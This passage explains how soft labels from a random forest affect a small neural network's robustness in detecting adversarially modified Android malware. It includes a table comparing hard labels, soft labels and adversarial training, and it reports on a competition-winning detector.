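With α = 0.2, the target is 0.99 for a malicious app that the forest rates 95% likely to be malware, and 0.92 for one it rates 60% likely. Uniform smoothing would give both a target of 0.90. The method is closer to distillation, and its results may not apply to ordinary label smoothing.

The table gives the percentage of 1,250 malicious apps that a small network detected. False alarms are harmless apps that it flagged.

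| Training | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.4 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Soft labels, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 77.4 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Soft labels, α = 0.4 | 0.8 | 79.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Adversarial training | 1.6 | 84.2 | 37.7 | 17.6 | 9.6 |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues conclude that an α of 0.1 or 0.2 improves robustness and that high values reduce it. With α = 0.4, most of the gain against 25 changes disappeared, and against 50 changes the network did worse than with hard labels. Adversarial training helped much more against 25 changes, but it also raised more false alarms, and flagging more inputs makes detection easier.

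The full system from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won a 2025 competition for detectors that withstand such attacks. Its most robust network combined adversarial training with soft labels at α = 0.5, well above the best range for soft labels alone. They did not report results for the same network without soft labels, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed to the win.
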